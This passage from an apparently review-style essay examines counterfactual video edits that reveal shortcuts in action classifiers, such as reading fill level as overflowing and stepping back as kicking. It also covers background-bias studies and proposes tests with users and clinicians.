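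The container's fill level seems a more likely explanation than the background. The visible changes are near the rim, and ordinary pouring and overflowing probably happen in similar kitchens. A very full glass often comes just before an overflow, so a classifier could learn to treat fullness as a sign of overflowing. Objects may also play a role. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) describes a strong object bias in this dataset, with models relying on objects that appear often. In the breaking examples, a classifier might respond to things that look brittle.

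The generator may also explain the missing spill. LD-ViCE keeps much of the original layout, and water running over a table would need new movement in several frames. If raising the liquid already produces the target label, the classifier's guidance is unlikely to add a spill. The edit then suggests that a fuller container was enough, perhaps together with changes too faint to see, but it doesn't show that the classifier makes no use of spilling.

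Researchers could test this without a generator by filming people who fill a glass to the brim and stop, then comparing the classifier's labels for these videos with its labels for half-filled glasses. They could also cut real overflow videos just before the first drop spills and take the usual 16 frames from what remains. If the classifier labels both the brim-full videos and the cut videos "overflows", it is using fullness. A similar test for breaking would use videos of people bending objects almost to breaking point and then releasing them.

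### Stepping backwards as kicking

Wang and colleagues used BTTF to explain an action classifier trained on NTU RGB+D, which has 60 action classes. Many of the edits look right, such as those that turn a person waving into one taking a selfie, pointing at something or staggering. The edits towards "kicking" look wrong because they consistently show somebody stepping backwards instead. The researchers traced this to training videos in which a second person dodges the kick, which is a likely shortcut for the classifier.

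This is the best-supported of the three cases. The prompt never mentioned kicking, so it couldn't have suggested the movement. The classifier had also been adversarially trained, which makes it less likely that an invisible pattern, rather than the retreat, flipped the label.

Still, the researchers inspected the videos after the edits, when they already knew what to look for. Videos of two people interacting contain many movements, and some would probably match whatever an edit showed. Wang and colleagues don't report how many "kicking" clips contain a retreat, or how often people retreat in the other 59 classes. If people also step back from punches or pushes, a retreat alone would be a poor sign of kicking.

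Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on the same training videos, in which many people step backwards, so it may draw a step more easily than a kick. The absence of kicks in the edits therefore doesn't show that the classifier fails to recognise them.

A stronger check would measure the classifier's predictions on real clips that separate the two movements.

| | Someone steps back | Nobody steps back |
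|---|---|---|
| Someone kicks | a kick and a dodge | a kick at the air |
| Nobody kicks | a person backing away | a person walking forwards |

If the classifier relies on backing away as a sign of kicking, it should often output "kicking" for a person who backs away, and it may miss some kicks at the air. It would make some errors even without this shortcut, since it is wrong on 45.8% of ordinary test videos. If those errors were spread evenly over the 59 wrong classes, each would receive about 0.8% of the videos. A "kicking" rate of 20% for people backing away, against 1% for people walking forwards, would be strong evidence of the shortcut.

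Another test would be to remove only the kicker from the two-person clips, and then only the dodger, to see whose movement raises the "kicking" score. The space left by the removed person would need a natural-looking background, or the classifier might respond to the hole.

The selfie edits were not checked in a comparable way, presumably because they looked right. But the classifier may output "taking a selfie" for any raised arm, and a convincing selfie edit would hide this. Researchers who investigate only strange-looking edits will miss shortcuts of this kind.

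### How much action classifiers use the background

Several studies have measured how well action classifiers perform when the action is removed from the video. One common tool, the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT), makes three altered versions of a video. The background-only version paints the people out. The human-only version replaces everything around them with a single colour. The swapped version puts them in front of the background from a video of a different action class.

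In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) used this tool on TimeSformer, a video classifier that receives eight frames. The last two columns of the table give TimeSformer's accuracy on altered videos as a share of its accuracy on the originals.

| Test videos | Accuracy on originals | Share kept with background only | Share kept with people only |
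|---|---|---|---|
| 32 Kinetics classes that depend on frame order | 80.9% | 77.0% | 23.4% |
| UCF101, all classes | 91.8% | 69.2% | 28.9% |
| 13 UCF101 classes that depend on frame order | 80.1% | 79.4% | 37.8% |
| 13 UCF101 classes that don't | 93.0% | 65.8% | 21.8% |

On the 32 Kinetics classes, the classifier was right about 62% of the time with nobody in the picture, and about 19% of the time with only the people. This is more surprising because the classifier found other signs for actions that people need to see in motion. Earlier researchers had selected these classes because human viewers did much worse when the frames were out of order.

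The figures probably overstate the contrast. A person on a plain coloured background looks unlike anything in the training data, and Kobayashi and colleagues themselves doubt that the human-only score is a suitable measure. Painting people out can also leave a faint moving blur, which might give the classifier information about the action. The "background" in these tests also includes objects, such as a piano, that are part of the action rather than its setting.

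In swapped videos, the person and the background suggest different actions. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) used these videos to test Slow-Only, an ordinary video classifier; CLIP and SigLIP2, which match pictures with text and received only the middle frame; and InternVL3, a vision-language model that can take several frames. Some tests offered all 400 Kinetics actions as possible answers, and others offered five: the person's action, the background's action and three random ones.

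| Model | Possible answers | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% |

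Every model chose the background's action more often than the person's. With 400 possible answers, though, Slow-Only chose neither in about 62% of the videos. The pasted people evidently confused it, so these percentages don't measure how much it relies on the background in normal videos. Comparing the two columns is more informative than looking at either figure alone.

Larger versions of InternVL3 recognised the person's action more often but made about as many background errors. Giving the model more frames increased correct action recognition and reduced background errors. Movement seems to reduce reliance on the setting, so results from single images may exaggerate the problem for video.

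The bias also differs greatly between classes. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP chose that class in 89% of cases and the person's action in under 4%. When it came from "dancing ballet" or "playing clarinet", CLIP never chose the background's class. Zhou and colleagues explain that some settings are distinctive and nearly always accompany one action, while people can play the clarinet almost anywhere. These figures come from single frames, so they may not hold for a video classifier.

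In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 50 Kinetics classes and gave the Slow-Only model just the segmented people. On swapped videos, the share of background errors fell from 23.4% to 2.1%. But accuracy on normal videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%, so much of the useful information had come from the background. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* cites earlier experiments with a similar result, in which many models reached about 50% accuracy after training on Kinetics-400 videos with the people painted out.

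A changed background may therefore show something an action classifier uses, even though it isn't part of the action. It may also be noise from the generator, so it has to be tested. The evidence for emotion classifiers is indirect, since none of these experiments used FERV39k or looked at microphones. Still, the results make a shortcut based on microphones more plausible than one would expect from the name of the task.

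The editing methods may also hide this sort of reliance. BTTF starts from the original first frame and keeps the colour statistics close to those of the original video. A classifier might recognise ice skating mainly by the ice, but BTTF would have trouble turning a gym floor into an ice rink, so it would have to find some movement, or some less visible change, that also produced the label. The edit could then suggest that the classifier recognises skating by movement, because the method held the scene nearly fixed.

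Zhou and colleagues' training experiments could provide a useful test of an editor. They trained a second version of Slow-Only with additional videos that put people in front of random scenes. Background errors fell from 23.4% to 14.4%, while accuracy on normal videos fell only from 49.9% to 46.6%. The same editor should therefore change backgrounds less for the second version than for the first. If it changed them just as much, the generator would probably be responsible for most of those changes. This test requires an editor that can change backgrounds.

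### Edits that people choose and classifiers ignore

LD-ViCE and BTTF look for changes that produce a new label. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025), which uses still images, instead starts with changes described in human terms, such as removing a car. An existing image editor makes them one at a time. The method doesn't use the classifier's gradients or any other internal information. This shows whether a classifier changes its answer when a person would.

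In one example, a classifier had to decide whether a driver should stop or go. The method removed the car blocking the road, which should have changed the answer to "go". A convolutional network, an older type of image classifier, still returned "stop". It changed its answer only after many more edits had heavily altered the picture, a result Spanos and colleagues describe as an adversarial example. A large vision-language model changed its answer at the same edit as the human participants.

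In the overflowing edits, the classifier changed its label before a viewer could see any overflow, whereas here it kept its label after the obstacle was gone. In both cases, the classifier and the viewer responded to different things, although the editing could be part of the cause. Removing a car may leave a shadow or a smudge that the classifier might respond to.

The example is fairly direct evidence that the network didn't need the visible car to predict "stop", but it doesn't show what the network used instead. *V-CECE* criticises methods that assume models reason with human concepts, but its own edits are also made of such concepts. They can show that a classifier differs from people more easily than they can show why. The vision-language model's agreement with people needs similar caution, because the model and a person can change their answers at the same edit for different reasons.

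### Users and clinicians

Neither Varshney and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a study with users or clinicians. Varshney and colleagues write that expert validation "remains essential", especially in medicine. No published study appears to have tested whether counterfactual edits help people understand a video classifier.

The nearest studies deal with other kinds of data. In *UniCoMTE* (2025), medical experts answered a questionnaire about whether the changes highlighted in counterfactual explanations for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) seemed plausible and useful for telling normal recordings from abnormal ones. The experts also thought that such explanations could help to train clinicians. However, a trainee might learn a classifier's shortcut as if it were a sign of disease.

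*Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* reports a user study of edited images in which participants preferred the method's edits as more meaningful and subtle. These preferences measure whether an edit is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the classifier. Viewers would probably rate the "kicking" edits poorly for meaning, but those edits revealed more about their classifier than a convincing kick would have.

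Research on clinical decisions, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, comes closer to practical use. Its explanations use measurements of a patient's movement, such as joint angles, to describe how an abnormal movement would have to change to count as normal. The researchers hypothesised that working through such changes would make people think more critically about an AI system's output and rely on it less blindly. A realistic edited video might have the same effect, but it could also make a wrong output more convincing.

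Cardiologists could check the heart video edits without judging the explanations, by measuring the ejection fraction in edited and unedited videos without knowing which were which. If the model predicted 35% for an edited video and the cardiologists also measured about 35%, the edit would have changed the heart's visible pumping. If they still measured the original 55%, the model must have responded to something else in the video. Their usual disagreement on unedited videos would show how large a gap matters.

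A user study should likewise ask participants to make predictions. They could watch several edits and then guess the classifier's labels for new, unedited clips, while a comparison group saw only saliency maps. Those who had seen the "kicking" edits ought to guess that the classifier will label a person backing away as "kicking", a guess that can be checked against its actual labels.
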